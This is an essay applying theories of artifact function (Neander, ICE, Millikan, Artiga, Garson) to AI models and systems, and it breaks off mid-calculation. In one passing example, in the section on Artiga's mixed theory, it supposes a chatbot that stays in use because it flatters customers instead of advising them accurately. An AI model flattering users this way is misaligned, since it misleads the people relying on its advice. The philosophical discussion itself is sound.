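# Whether an AI System's Purpose Can Be Read from the Artifact Itself

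## What it means to ask what an AI system is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* gives the usual definition of an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify because nobody makes them intentionally, and a stick thrown for a dog doesn't qualify because nobody has modified it. Spoons and bridges meet all three conditions. Software is a less obvious case because a program is not a physical object, but the entry lists it as a candidate, and a trained AI model belongs with it.

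Most artifacts have a function, which is what they are for, not everything they happen to do. Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its function. This disagreement matters in practice for AI because one model may write poems, correct code and mark essays, while some laws, above all the European Union's AI Act, attach duties to an AI system according to its purpose. Anyone who applies such a law needs to know where a system's purpose comes from and how to identify it.

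### Function, effect, use, ability and goal

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function, and the sound is only an effect. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, pairs the heart with a laptop fan, which cools the computer and also hums. Both noises are regular, and doctors find the sound of the heart useful, so neither regularity nor usefulness is enough to make an effect a function.

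A thing can be used for something other than its purpose. A screwdriver used to open a paint tin is still a tool for driving screws. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas 2010), a book on the philosophy of engineering, describes people standing on chairs to change light bulbs and robbers driving cars into shop fronts. Such uses do not all have the same standing. Manufacturers' warranties withdraw cover after improper use, which would make no sense unless some uses were proper.

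An ability is what a thing can do, whether or not anyone ever has it do so. A coin can turn a screw, but it is not a screwdriver. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, points out that an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a large boat, though nobody built it for that. A thing can also be unable to do what it is for. People call a fan broken when it cannot cool anything, because cooling is still what it is for. A brick cannot cool a laptop either, but there is nothing wrong with the brick. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a short book on ends and goals in nature, treats this difference between malfunction and mere lack of function as something every theory has to explain. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, so that failing to do it counts as a malfunction.

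Goals are the hardest thing to distinguish from functions, particularly with AI. For Tugby, a goal-directed system acts to bring about some end, while a part has a function when it contributes to an end. A thermostat's goal is to keep a room at a set temperature, and the function of the metal strip inside it is to gauge the temperature. The goal of a chess program in a children's toy, in the sense of the outcome its moves tend towards, is to win, but its function is to teach or amuse a child. A version that beat every six-year-old within twelve moves would achieve its goal each time but be a bad toy. The everyday word "purpose" covers both ideas, but the dispute among theories of artifacts is about function.

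### Code, weights and the system around them

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A line of code might reject a loan application if the income field is below some figure, and another programmer can read that line and follow it. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, the code is fairly short and general. It specifies the architecture, meaning which arithmetic operations the computer performs and in what order. What the network does with a given input depends on its weights, the numbers used in those operations, and a large language model has billions of them.

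Nobody types the weights in. Training sets them. The weights start out random, and the training software feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the wanted output, and computes a single number, the loss *L*, that measures how far off the output was. It then moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

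Here η is the size of the step. The software repeats this over a great many examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, the output is a probability for each word fragment that might come next, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the fragment that actually came next. After this first round, developers usually fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. The procedure takes in examples and a measure of error, but no step in it records why anyone wanted the result.

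A weight file does nothing on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the line between "model" and "system". They propose defining an AI model as the trained weights plus the architecture needed to run them, and an AI system as one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot (its system prompt) belong to the system, as does a database the chatbot consults. The small sets of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods attach to an unchanged base model belong to the model. An output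 filter may belong to either, depending on whether it has trained weights of its own.

The distinction between a model and a system matters for purpose because Sun and colleagues refuse to define a model by any particular task. They argue that the whole system, rather than the model alone, often does the recommending or classifying. They cite the case of AlienChat, a Chinese app. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added elicited the behaviour.

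Two examples show that people would agree more readily on the purpose of some AI artifacts than others. The first is a language model with open weights, which anyone may download. One company uses it to build a homework helper, another uses it to draft emails, and a third uses it to read job applications and rank the applicants. The weight file is identical in all three products, which differ only in their instructions, interface and surrounding software. The second example is a small network that a hospital's engineers trained only to flag tumours on scans. It takes in an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. Nearly everyone would give the same answer if asked what the tumour network is for. People would disagree about the language model. Some would name three purposes, some would name a single vague one such as "producing text", and some would say that only the three products have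 purposes.

### What makes a purpose true, and what reveals it

Discussions of AI often confuse the question of how we know what a system is for with the question of what makes that its purpose. We answer the first with evidence and the second with what philosophers call truth-makers, the facts that make a claim true. Tugby's first requirement for any theory of function is that it identify these truth-makers.

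An AI system's purpose might be determined by facts outside the system and still be readable from the system most of the time. Similarly, whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it and with what authority, and neither fact is part of the paper. The paper still carries traces of those facts, such as a watermark and a particular ink, so it makes sense for a shopkeeper to check for them. That check can fail, because a perfect forgery would have all the same traces.

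A purpose can be objective even if it lies outside the object. The philosopher John Searle holds that functions are "never intrinsic to the physics of any phenomenon" and depend on the people who make and use things. But Kroes (2003) explains in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, a critical study of this view, that Searle also thinks anyone can establish objectively whether an object is a screwdriver.

In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) imagines an archaeologist from Mars who visits the Earth after a catastrophe and digs up two objects, far apart, that even the finest analysis cannot distinguish. Their material and shape let her rule out trousers, tyres, drinking vessels and antifreeze, but Eaton argues that no microscope will show her what they were for. Ruling out purposes in this way narrows the possibilities a great deal for the tumour network, since a program that can only turn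 an image into one number was not made to write letters. It helps much less with the language model, because the more things an artifact can do, the fewer purposes its abilities exclude.

Dennett is more hopeful and cites real cases. Divers found the Antikythera mechanism, an intricate set of bronze gears from ancient Greece, in a shipwreck, with nobody left to ask about it. Scholars worked out how fast each wheel would turn and found that the device would have accurately shown the planets' motions as astronomers then understood them. Dennett takes this as close to proof that it was a planetarium. Such reasoning can also count against a hypothesis. A historian had guessed that the *cerce*, a device that medieval builders used on cathedral vaults, was a movable piece of staging. A later scholar objected that it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that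 the surviving vaults do not have.

Eaton and Dennett conflict less than they seem to. Eaton denies that physical analysis alone is enough, and Dennett's two detectives each needed something besides the object, Greek astronomy in one case and the vaults in the other.

People who disagree about what makes a claim about an artifact's function true can still use the same evidence. Eaton denies that a maker's intentions determine an artifact's function, but still considers makers good informants, because they usually choose which version of a thing to reproduce and know what they chose it for. Labels are also useful but fallible evidence. Dennett imagines a faded label that might read "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint", and advises finding out what the liquid does before drinking it.

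### The duplicate test

Kroes argues that physical properties cannot distinguish proper functions from accidental ones. A coin and a screwdriver can both turn screws because of their physical make-up, so having a make-up that can turn screws cannot be what makes one of them a screwdriver. The argument is good but incomplete, because the two objects differ physically in many other ways. An opponent could say that the handle makes the difference, or how well the shape suits the task.

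Eaton's pair of objects closes that gap, and software allows a stricter version of it. Suppose two groups that have never heard of each other produce bit-identical weight files. The hospital's engineers made theirs to flag tumours. The other group, who work for a chip maker and have no interest in tumours, ran a public training recipe on a new processor and kept the resulting file as a reference to check whether later chips reproduce it exactly. Can the two files differ in purpose?

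The coincidence is less unlikely than it sounds, because training is arithmetic. Two groups that used the same public images, code and starting random numbers, on hardware that calculates in exactly the same way, would get the same file. If each group had started from its own random numbers, a match would be practically impossible.

If the second group had been an insurer that wanted to refuse cover to the sick, both files would still have been for flagging tumours, and only the further aim would have differed. The chip maker is a clearer example of a difference in purpose because, in its file, flagging tumours is only a by-product, like the sound of the heart. A company that downloads the language model gets another copy of something that already exists, much as each bottle of a named perfume is another instance of that perfume, so the duplicate test needs files with separate origins. Even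 then, someone who identifies a model with its pattern of numbers, as some philosophers identify a symphony with an abstract structure of sounds, will say that the hospital and the chip maker have the same model. For that person, the question is whether one model can have both purposes.

If two identical model files can have different purposes, then no fact about the numbers in them settles what a model is for, however well anyone understands those numbers. If they cannot, the whole purpose is in the file and a good enough inspection would find it. Even if identical files can differ in purpose, inspection would still provide some evidence, because most networks that are good at finding tumours were made by people who wanted tumours found.

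### Four demands on a theory

A theory of function can be treated as a procedure that takes in certain facts and produces a purpose. Houkes and Vermaas set four demands for judging whether the result is any good.

A theory of artifact functions must allow an artifact a limited number of lasting proper functions alongside passing, accidental ones, so that a chair is for sitting on even while someone stands on it. It must also leave room for malfunction, which is harder for a language model than for a tumour-detection network. A missed tumour is plainly a failure, but an invented historical date is a failure in a homework helper and may well be a success in a tool for novelists, though the same weights produced it. Third, the theory must require some support for ascribing even a passing function, because materials restrict what things can do. A text-only model cannot read scans, whatever its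 user wishes. Finally, the theory must give sensible answers about new inventions. The first zip fastener was for joining two edges of cloth, although no zip had done so before.

Houkes and Vermaas say that the list is a choice and to some extent arbitrary, and they invite critics to build a better one. In *Of marigold beer*, a 2003 reply to an earlier paper of theirs, the philosopher Beth Preston recommended dropping the fourth demand to keep the social side of artifact function in view. Artiga keeps that demand and adds others, including that a theory allow a thing to have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform. His example is an amulet against the evil eye. Another might be a program that a company sells as able to read honesty from a photograph. A theory that easily meets this added demand will tend to have trouble meeting the demand for support, and vice versa,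 at least if support means that the thing could really do the job.

Three rival families of theory address these demands. According to intentional theories, an artifact is for whatever its makers, deployers or users intend it to do. According to etiological theories, it is for the effect whose earlier occurrence explains why the artifact exists or why people kept it. According to causal-role theories, the function of a part is what it contributes to an ability of the larger system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter within an email system.

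## Purpose as what makers and users intend

In the simplest intentional theory of function, an object's function depends only on what somebody wanted it to do. The philosopher Karen Neander stated this theory in 1991, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She held that when a designer chooses an artifact because she "believes or hopes" it will produce a certain effect, that effect becomes its function. A person who designs a hammer gives it the function of delivering hard blows. A person who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel the same function, even if nobody has ever used a heel that way before.

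On this view the tumour network is an easy case. The hospital's engineers wanted something that would flag tumours, trained a network they hoped would do it, and kept the result for that reason. No step of the training recorded this intention, but it is enough to give the network its purpose. The view can also account for new inventions, and for malfunction, because what the designer wanted does not change when the object breaks.

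The view is worse at separating proper functions from passing ones, since it gives the hammer and the heel the same status. It also requires no evidence that the object could do the job. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer's intention is clear, but the result is not a spacecraft.

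### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, treat intentions as central but tie them to use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, involving an artifact, that should achieve a user's goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and filling the filter with grounds, so it is a use plan for the grounds as well as the percolator. They say that designing consists mainly of working out such a plan and passing it on. Describing a new object for somebody to build is optional, so a person who finds a new use for an old object and teaches it to others is also a designer.

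Their theory gives the conditions under which an agent *a* may justifiably say that an object *x* has the function of φ-ing (doing some particular thing), relative to a use plan *p* and a body of support *A*:

- I: *a* believes that *x* can φ, and that *p* achieves its goal partly because *x* can φ.
- C: *a* can use *A* to justify both of these beliefs.
- E: either *a* passed *p* on to other people and vouched for the beliefs, or *a* learned *p* from others, together with testimony that its designer holds them.

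The letters stand for intention, causal role and evolution. The third is called evolution because plans pass from designer to user and then from user to user. De Ridder quotes an earlier wording of E, which also required that the plan's developers had deliberately selected *x* for its capacity to φ.

In a plan for the tumour network, a technician might load a scan, the network return a number, and a radiologist take a second look at every scan that scores above 0.3. The engineers believe that the network can tell scans with tumours from scans without, and that the plan catches more tumours because of this. They can support both beliefs with results on scans kept out of training. They chose this network over others for its accuracy, wrote the plan into a manual and told the radiologists that it works. A radiologist needs far less to meet the conditions. She may not know how a neural network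 operates, but she has read the manual, and De Ridder counts testimony as acceptable support for an inexperienced user.

The figure of 0.3 appears nowhere in the weight file. Without an instruction for using the score, the output is only a number, which people could use for different purposes. A lecturer, for example, might discard every scan that scores above 0.3 to assemble a set of healthy scans for students.

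Because clause I concerns beliefs, which can be false, the theory allows for malfunction. Suppose the network has learned to react to a small mark that the cancer ward's scanner leaves on its images. The engineers tested the network on scans from the same scanners, so the results looked excellent. Their belief that it can detect tumours is false but well supported, so they can justifiably say that the network is for flagging tumours. When it fails to flag them in another hospital, it is therefore malfunctioning.

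De Ridder found a gap in clause I, which requires the agent to believe that the object can φ. If a practical joker removes the microphone from a phone, a user who discovers the fault no longer believes that the phone can do its job, so it seems to lose its function the moment she notices. De Ridder repairs the clause by letting the agent believe either that the object can φ or that it should be able to, given what its designers communicated.

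Neander's theory determines what a thing's function is, while ICE determines when a particular person may ascribe one, relative to a particular plan. De Ridder nevertheless draws a conclusion about functions themselves, that artifacts have none on their own and acquire them only in a setting of plans, users and designers. Anyone who wants a single answer to what a thing is for then needs a way to pick out one plan. Houkes and Vermaas do this with proper use, which means following a plan that has become a social institution, typically because recognised designers made it and passed it on. There is such a plan for the hammer but not for the heel of the shoe.

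### When designer, deployer and user disagree

Suppose a manager at a second hospital buys the tumour network to grade radiologists by counting how often their reports disagree with it. The radiologists there use it to settle arguments about difficult scans. The engineers who built it had neither use in mind.

One answer is that the designers' goal takes priority. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an algorithm that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when its information is ambiguous. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone cannot explain this behaviour, and that we also need to know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. An AI system may set smaller goals for itself, but for Popa these serve a goal that people chose. Popa's main concern is responsibility, however,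 and medical staff who judged the software suitable for a particular patient may share the blame with the designers. The manager at the second hospital made that kind of judgement, for a reason the engineers never had.

Aspirin is a good counterexample to giving designers priority. Companies now sell it both as an occasional high dose against pain and as a daily low dose to prevent cardiovascular problems. On the plan-based view that Houkes and Vermaas develop, the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. Plate armour, by contrast, lost its old purpose when people found new uses for it. A theory that fixes an object's function permanently when it is made cannot explain either case. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on whether AI output can count as law, makes a similar point using the legal philosopher Ehrenberg's distinction between "design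 function" and "use function". It notes that even people who more or less equate an object's proper function with its design function accept that its use function can eventually take over.

Under ICE, the engineers, the manager and the radiologists can each ascribe a function relative to their own plan without conflict, provided their grounds are good. The manager may well fail clause C, because disagreement with the network could be poor evidence of a radiologist's skill. The radiologists' habit qualifies once they teach it to one another. The proper use depends on which plan the wider community treats as standard, not on any one party's intention. The hardest decision in an intentional theory therefore rests on a social fact, which may not exist yet for a network released last month. A legislator can avoid the wait by deciding in advance whose intention counts, as the EU AI Act does by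 naming the provider.

### Koslicki's case against the maker's last word

Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, denies that makers have the final say about what they have made. She argues mainly against Amie Thomasson, who compares the inventor of a new kind of artifact to a parent naming a child. On Thomasson's view, the inventor can no more be wrong about what it takes to be one of the new things than the parent can be wrong about the name, although she may fail to build one. Koslicki asks what kind of thing an artifact is, a wider question than what it is for, but most of her cases concern function.

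In one example, Alexander Graham Bell intends his telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and later users take it up for talking at a distance. If makers' intentions determine an artifact's purpose, every telephone since then has been a hearing aid. A defender of this view might reply that Bell had a more general intention, to turn sound into electronic signals for any use. Koslicki objects that this misdescribes what Bell had in mind. She gives more attention to Simon Evnine's reply that the later users are also makers, because they created a second kind of artifact by deliberately changing the standard use. This reply fits AI fairly well, since a company that turns an open language model into a homework helper has arguably made something new, even if it has not changed any of the model's weights.

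Another case shows that making something new cannot be too easy. Someone declares that a pen is a thermometer, ties a string to it and hangs it by the window. Koslicki denies that this produces even a defective thermometer. The attempt failed, and there is still only a pen. A company that writes "you are a tumour detector" into the instructions of a text-only language model, and then sells it to hospitals, has similarly failed to make a tumour detector. ICE gives the right result here because clause C requires a justified belief that the product can read scans, and nobody at the company could have one.

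Koslicki's last case also counts against giving authority to users. Somebody makes the first amulet to ward off evil spirits, and other people go on making and wearing amulets for the same reason. Since there are no evil spirits, Koslicki thinks that the makers and users may all be wrong about what they have, which might be better classed as jewellery. Makers and users agree about what amulets are, so transferring authority from one to the other changes nothing.

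ICE gives an odd result for the program sold as able to read honesty from a photograph, a modern counterpart to the amulet. If the seller has never tested the program and has no reason to think it works, the seller fails clause C. A buyer who has read a confident brochure from an apparently competent firm may pass, because testimony counts as support and engineering firms are usually reliable about their products. The buyer could then justifiably say that the program is for detecting honesty, while its makers could not. This result is tolerable in a theory of justification but would be strange in a theory of what the program's function really is.

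Koslicki's own proposal starts from the object and its capacities, including those it would have after a repair. A prototype can-opener that opens no cans is still a can-opener, because somebody could fix it. She admits that this leaves open which of the almost endless things an object can do is its function. The difficulty is worse for weight files, because anyone can turn a network into any other network of the same architecture by overwriting its numbers. The tumour network is therefore one "repair" away from being a network that finds fractures. Koslicki allows only repairs that fit the object's essence, but it is hard to say what the essence of a weight file is without first deciding what the file is for. Her cases show that an intention needs support from what the object can do, but they give no reason to think that an object's capacities alone determine its function.

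### Parts that nobody designed

Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, argues that the components of an opaque neural network have no functions that derive from anyone's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, outlines the argument. To intend that a part do some job, an engineer needs beliefs about how the part works. Training produces the inner workings of an opaque network, so its engineers, unlike a watchmaker who knows what each wheel is for, have no such beliefs about its components.

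Clause I of the ICE theory makes Hurshman's premise plausible. If nobody has examined a unit in the tumour network, nobody believes that it can detect irregular edges, and so nobody can justifiably say that detecting them is its function. The argument does not apply to the network as a whole, because the engineers do have beliefs about what it can do.

The 2026 abstract contains a reply based on "deployment functions". An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next fragment of text. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to what the system is for, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

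The abstract supports this with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of such structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming the plates. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly describes neural networks as organised components whose coordinated work makes up what the model is supposed to do.

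The concrete example refutes the claim that a part can't have a function if people don't know about it. People who want something from a whole give its parts a goal to contribute to, even if they don't know about the parts. Hurshman could still object, correctly, that nobody intended anything of the minerals in particular. But the reply is only that intentions give parts their functions indirectly, so the remaining dispute is partly about what to call an intended function.

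The reply draws heavily on causal-role theory. In Robert Cummins's version, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it, and the 2026 abstract describes components in nearly the same way. Intentions only determine which capacity matters, but the abstract treats this as decisive. On its account, the system is supposed to do what people deploy it to do, and a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning. For Cummins, the component would merely be playing a different role.

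The definition alone does not support that claim. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes by doing F, so one that has stopped doing F strictly has no function to fail at. The word "characteristic" adds a standard: what such parts normally do, or what this one used to do. A builder can compare a bad batch of concrete with good ones. In the tumour network, a unit that responds to irregular edges on most scans but misses one can be judged against its usual response. But if a disk error permanently corrupts the unit, it can be judged only against the file as it was before the error. That is a fact about the file's past, though not about its training, and the abstract was meant to make component functions independent of training history.

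Shortcuts are a further problem for the definition. The unit that reacts to the mark from the cancer ward's scanner helps the network flag tumours in the hospital that trained it, so by the definition, reacting to the mark is the unit's function there, although the engineers would call it a defect. A defender could answer that the engineers want a network that works on scans from any machine, and that the unit does not contribute to that. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the unit's function depend on exactly how someone describes the deployment.

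On the account of whole systems, a system also acquires functions very easily, because using it counts for as much as designing it. Someone who practises insults on a polite customer-service chatbot thereby gives it the function of trading insults. Without something like Houkes and Vermaas's notion of proper use, the company's use of the chatbot for customer service has no priority over the insulter's use.

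The abstract's best argument for letting deployment decide is practical. Researchers who study the inside of a network mostly want to predict its failures and make it more useful, so they care how its parts serve the tasks people use it for now, which may not be the tasks that training favoured. If that is right, they can learn what a unit does by inspecting the network, but they cannot say what the unit is for until somebody has said what the network is for. A unit that helps keep dates accurate might have a function in the homework helper and none in a tool for novelists, even though the weights are the same.

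### A model for whatever users ask

The developer of the open language model might describe its purpose as doing whatever users ask. In 2009, Houkes and Vermaas made a similar point about mobile phones and electronic organisers, which they said play a part in many definite use plans "or none clearly".

Koslicki's complaint about a generalised Bell does not apply here, because the developer may actually have had the broad intention. But such a broad intention makes it hard to say what counts as a malfunction. If the model's purpose is to do whatever users ask, it malfunctions whenever it fails to name next week's lottery numbers, and no developer could justify believing that it can name them. If its purpose is to do only what users ask that it is able to do, then anything it consistently fails at falls outside its purpose, and only occasional slips count as malfunctions.

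A more modest description works better. The people who download open weights are often developers, and the plan for them might be to download the file, add instructions or fine-tune it, test the result and build a product around it. This plan relies on the model's ability to follow instructions reasonably well. Test results can justify the original developer's belief in that ability, and the developer can pass the plan on in the documentation. A model that ignored its instructions would be malfunctioning. The homework helper, the email drafter and the program that ranks job applicants have narrower functions, each from its own plan, so whether an invented date counts as a malfunction depends on the plan.

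Clause E removes some purposes from the list. If a person uses the model to choose names for her goldfish, having learned this from nobody and told nobody, the model gains that function immediately on Neander's view but not under ICE. If she then recommends the method to her friends, and it works, the model has that function under ICE too. This condition is easy to meet, so a popular language model will still have a very long list of functions.

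Some of a maker's intentions have no bearing on function. Houkes and Vermaas point out that a company may produce a phone to increase its market share, but that this is no reason to classify the phone as a market-share-enlarger, along with cars and laptops other companies made for the same reason. Likewise, a laboratory might release a model's weights to draw developers away from a rival, but that is not what the model is for, because it is not part of the plan that the laboratory gives to users.

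People can also lie about what they intend. Suppose a company labels its applicant-ranking program "for research only" while its sales staff teach personnel departments to draw up shortlists with it. On Neander's view, the label is misleading evidence, and the function is whatever the company really wanted. ICE gives the same answer for a different reason, since shortlisting is the plan users actually receive.

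The two theories differ on a more thorough deception. Suppose a company sells an app as a sleep tracker but built it only to collect recordings from bedrooms, and its customers suspect nothing. Under ICE, they can justifiably call the app a sleep tracker, because they have a plan for using it, the maker's testimony and apparently good grounds. On Neander's view, they are wrong about what it is for. When De Ridder explains why users may take a designer's word, he assumes that designers are competent and tell the truth about functions, and he adds that legal and social sanctions support this assumption. Where sanctions are unlikely, a stated purpose is much weaker evidence of a real one.

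### Two identical files with two purposes

Both intentional theories imply that the two files in the duplicate test can differ in purpose. The hospital's engineers chose their file because it could flag tumours. The chip maker's plan for checking later processors relies only on its file being an exact record.

The hospital and the chip maker would count different things as failures. If the network misses tumours on images from a new scanner, the hospital has a faulty tool, but nothing is wrong with the chip maker's reference. If one weight changes in its last binary digit, the chip maker's file is useless as a reference, but the hospital would probably never notice. Someone who thinks the two groups have the same model, because the pattern of numbers is the same, can say, as with the aspirin tablet, that one model has two functions under two plans, but the numbers would still not determine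 either function.

De Ridder makes the general point with the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that drove water pumps. A complete account of its boiler, piston and beam shows that it can drive a pump, but not that driving pumps is its purpose, because the engine could also tear things apart. De Ridder argues that an object's proper function, unlike its capacities, which belong to the object, is a relation to things outside it.

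On an intentional theory, inspecting an AI system can at best give evidence of its purpose, and that evidence can mislead. For example, the chip maker's file would pass every test that a tumour detector should pass.

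## Purpose as the result of a history of selection

On an intentional theory, the hospital's engineers gave the tumour network its purpose by wanting it to do something. On an etiological theory, a thing's function is the effect that historically explains why it exists or why people kept it. Hearts and eyes are the usual examples, because they seem to be for something although nobody designed them. Neural networks may be another example, since a long training process explains why their weights have the values they do.

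### Wright's formula and its repairs

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z results from X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts make a sound, so only pumping is a function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with basing the whole theory on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit. A belt buckle that happens to stop a bullet benefits its owner, but stopping bullets is not its function, because that is not why the buckle is there.

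The formula is too broad. In a counterexample that Godfrey-Smith adapts from Christopher Boorse, a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. If it did not, the current would wash the small rock away. So the small rock is there because it holds up the large one, and the large one stays up because the small one is there. The small rock meets both of the formula's conditions, but it has no purpose.

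Defective things cause a different problem. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, so it can hardly be there because it pumps. The obvious answer is that earlier hearts pumped, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright refused to read his "because" as a claim about the past. She makes the past essential. In rough outline, an item A has the proper function F if one of these conditions holds:

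- A is a copy of earlier items that did F, and A exists partly because they did.
- A is the product of something that itself has the function of bringing about F, and that normally does so by producing things like A.

The rock fails both conditions. The diseased heart meets the first, because its owner's ancestors had hearts that pumped. Millikan calls functions of the second kind derived proper functions. She offers this as a theory of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, not as an account of what people have in mind when they use the word.

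In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defends a similar theory of biological functions, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. She disagrees with Millikan about method, because she thinks conceptual analysis is important to the philosophy of science. She also held that an artifact's function is whatever its designer believed or hoped it would do. The two views fit together if designing is also a kind of selection. Natural selection depends on effects that traits have already had, but a designer can choose something because she expects it to work.

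Godfrey-Smith notes that Millikan's repair excludes functions that arise through individual learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that learning can recruit a brain state to control a movement because that state indicates something, such as the presence of food, and that indicating it then becomes the state's function. Wright's formula fits this case, but Millikan's repair excludes it because the brain state is not a copy of earlier states that did the same job. The same problem arises for a neural network's weights, because training alters them in place.

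### From hounds' ears to forks

Eaton uses dog breeding to extend the theory to artifacts. Breeders gave the basset hound long ears because they help trap scent while the dog tracks small game. Few people in the United States hunt with bassets now, but breeders still select for long ears because buyers find them cute, so the ears have a new function even though their shape is the same.

Tools have a similar history, according to Eaton. The table fork grew out of the knife through many small changes, and people copied the versions that served them better. A tool succeeds when some members of a society value what it does, whether or not its maker intended that use. Thomas Edison saw the phonograph mainly as a tool for jobs such as dictation, but people went on making phonographs because they played music. Forks are also good for whisking eggs and scrubbing pots, but people don't keep making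 them for those reasons. A tool can also keep its function while rarely performing it. In a survey that Eaton cites, only about one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, but that is still what paper clips are for.

Eaton thinks a maker's goals could only get into an object by something like magic. This is a poor objection to intentional theories, which need only say that a function is a relation between an object and people. Selection theories also explain function by something outside the object, such as the history of forks in the case of a fork.

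According to Artiga, Beth Preston also holds that some artifacts get their functions through a process that resembles natural selection, with variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying. Ancient projectile points are a good example, because people seem to have reproduced the shapes that killed animals. Preston also accepts causal-role functions as a separate kind.

An open-weight language model fits this theory unusually well. Each download is an exact copy of an earlier file, and developers often download a model because earlier copies worked for somebody else. If most developers download it because it writes good code, then under this theory its function is to write code, even if the laboratory that released it intended it to write essays.

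### Prototypes, amulets and Artiga's mixed theory

The first item of a new kind has no ancestors, so if the hospital's network was the first to flag tumours, no earlier success explains why it exists. Eaton replies that inventions are always modifications of existing things, and that Edison built on French machines, one of which could record sound but not play it back. But some machine had to be the first to play sound back, and playing it back was surely its purpose.

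Millikan's account of derived functions handles this case better. She holds that an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended. When the engineers' intention to flag tumours leads them to build a network, the network inherits that function, and keeps it even if it never flags anything. She recalls Christopher Robin, who says that his toy train's brake is a very good one but hasn't worked yet. It is funny that he calls the brake good when it has never worked, but it is still a brake. On this account, etiological and intentional theories agree about every prototype. They still disagree about whether intentions get their own purposes from history.

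Objects that people copy for an effect they never had are harder for this theory to explain. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet against the evil eye, has sold for generations but has never warded it off, so that effect can't explain why people keep copying the amulet. According to Artiga, Preston recognizes the problem these cases pose but leaves them out because she thinks no theory can meet every demand. A strict etiological theorist could look for an effect the amulet does have, such as making its wearer feel safe. Similarly, if firms keep buying the program sold as a way to read honesty from photographs because it makes managers feel sure of their decisions, then on this theory the program's purpose is to make managers feel sure, even though neither they nor the seller would describe it that way.

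Artiga combines the two families of theory. In his account, a paradigm case of an artifact with function F meets two conditions. First, people have reproduced things of its type partly because they did F. Second, an agent with some control over the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for F. An artifact that meets only one condition has F as a marginal function. Hammers meet both conditions, while amulets meet only the second. A totem pole that unintentionally strengthens a tribe's sense of identity meets only the first. Because the agent must have some control over the artifact, a person at home who decides that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest does not give it that function. Artiga also thinks an artifact can have a function without ever having had rivals. His umbrella would still be for keeping off rain if it were the only model there had ever been.

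On this theory, the tumour network starts with a marginal function and gains a paradigm function when other hospitals copy it because it works. Artiga defends the label "marginal" partly by observing that an amulet's function explains almost nothing about its form. But the tumour network's function explains much about it from the start, including the choice of training images and the single number it returns. The fact that the network was built for this job therefore seems to matter more here than whether it was later copied.

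The theory is also incomplete when its two conditions identify different effects. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to give accurate advice, but it stays in use because it flatters customers. The chatbot then has two marginal functions and no paradigm one. Artiga says that for Post-it notes, the users' intentions and the history of copying matter more than the inventor's original aim of making a very strong glue, but he gives no general rule for weighing the two conditions.

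### Is training selection?

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) drops the requirement of copying. Garson holds that a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it either to leave more copies than other members of a population or to last better than they did. He calls the second differential retention. In a newborn rat, for example, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but after two weeks only one does. The connections compete, and the winner acquires the function of doing whatever let it win, although no connection has copied itself. Garson intends this as a theory of biological functions, so applying it to AI extends it.

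The population requirement excludes rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but one rock's survival makes no difference to another's, so they are not a population. For rocks that lie in a pile and grind each other down, Garson counts the pairs that affect each other. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, a ratio of 0.4, which makes the pile at best a poor example of a population. He admits that any cut-off for this ratio would be somewhat arbitrary.

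Now take the smallest possible case of training, a network with one weight *w* and the loss (*w* − 1)². The loss is lowest at *w* = 1. If *w* starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, one gradient step gives:

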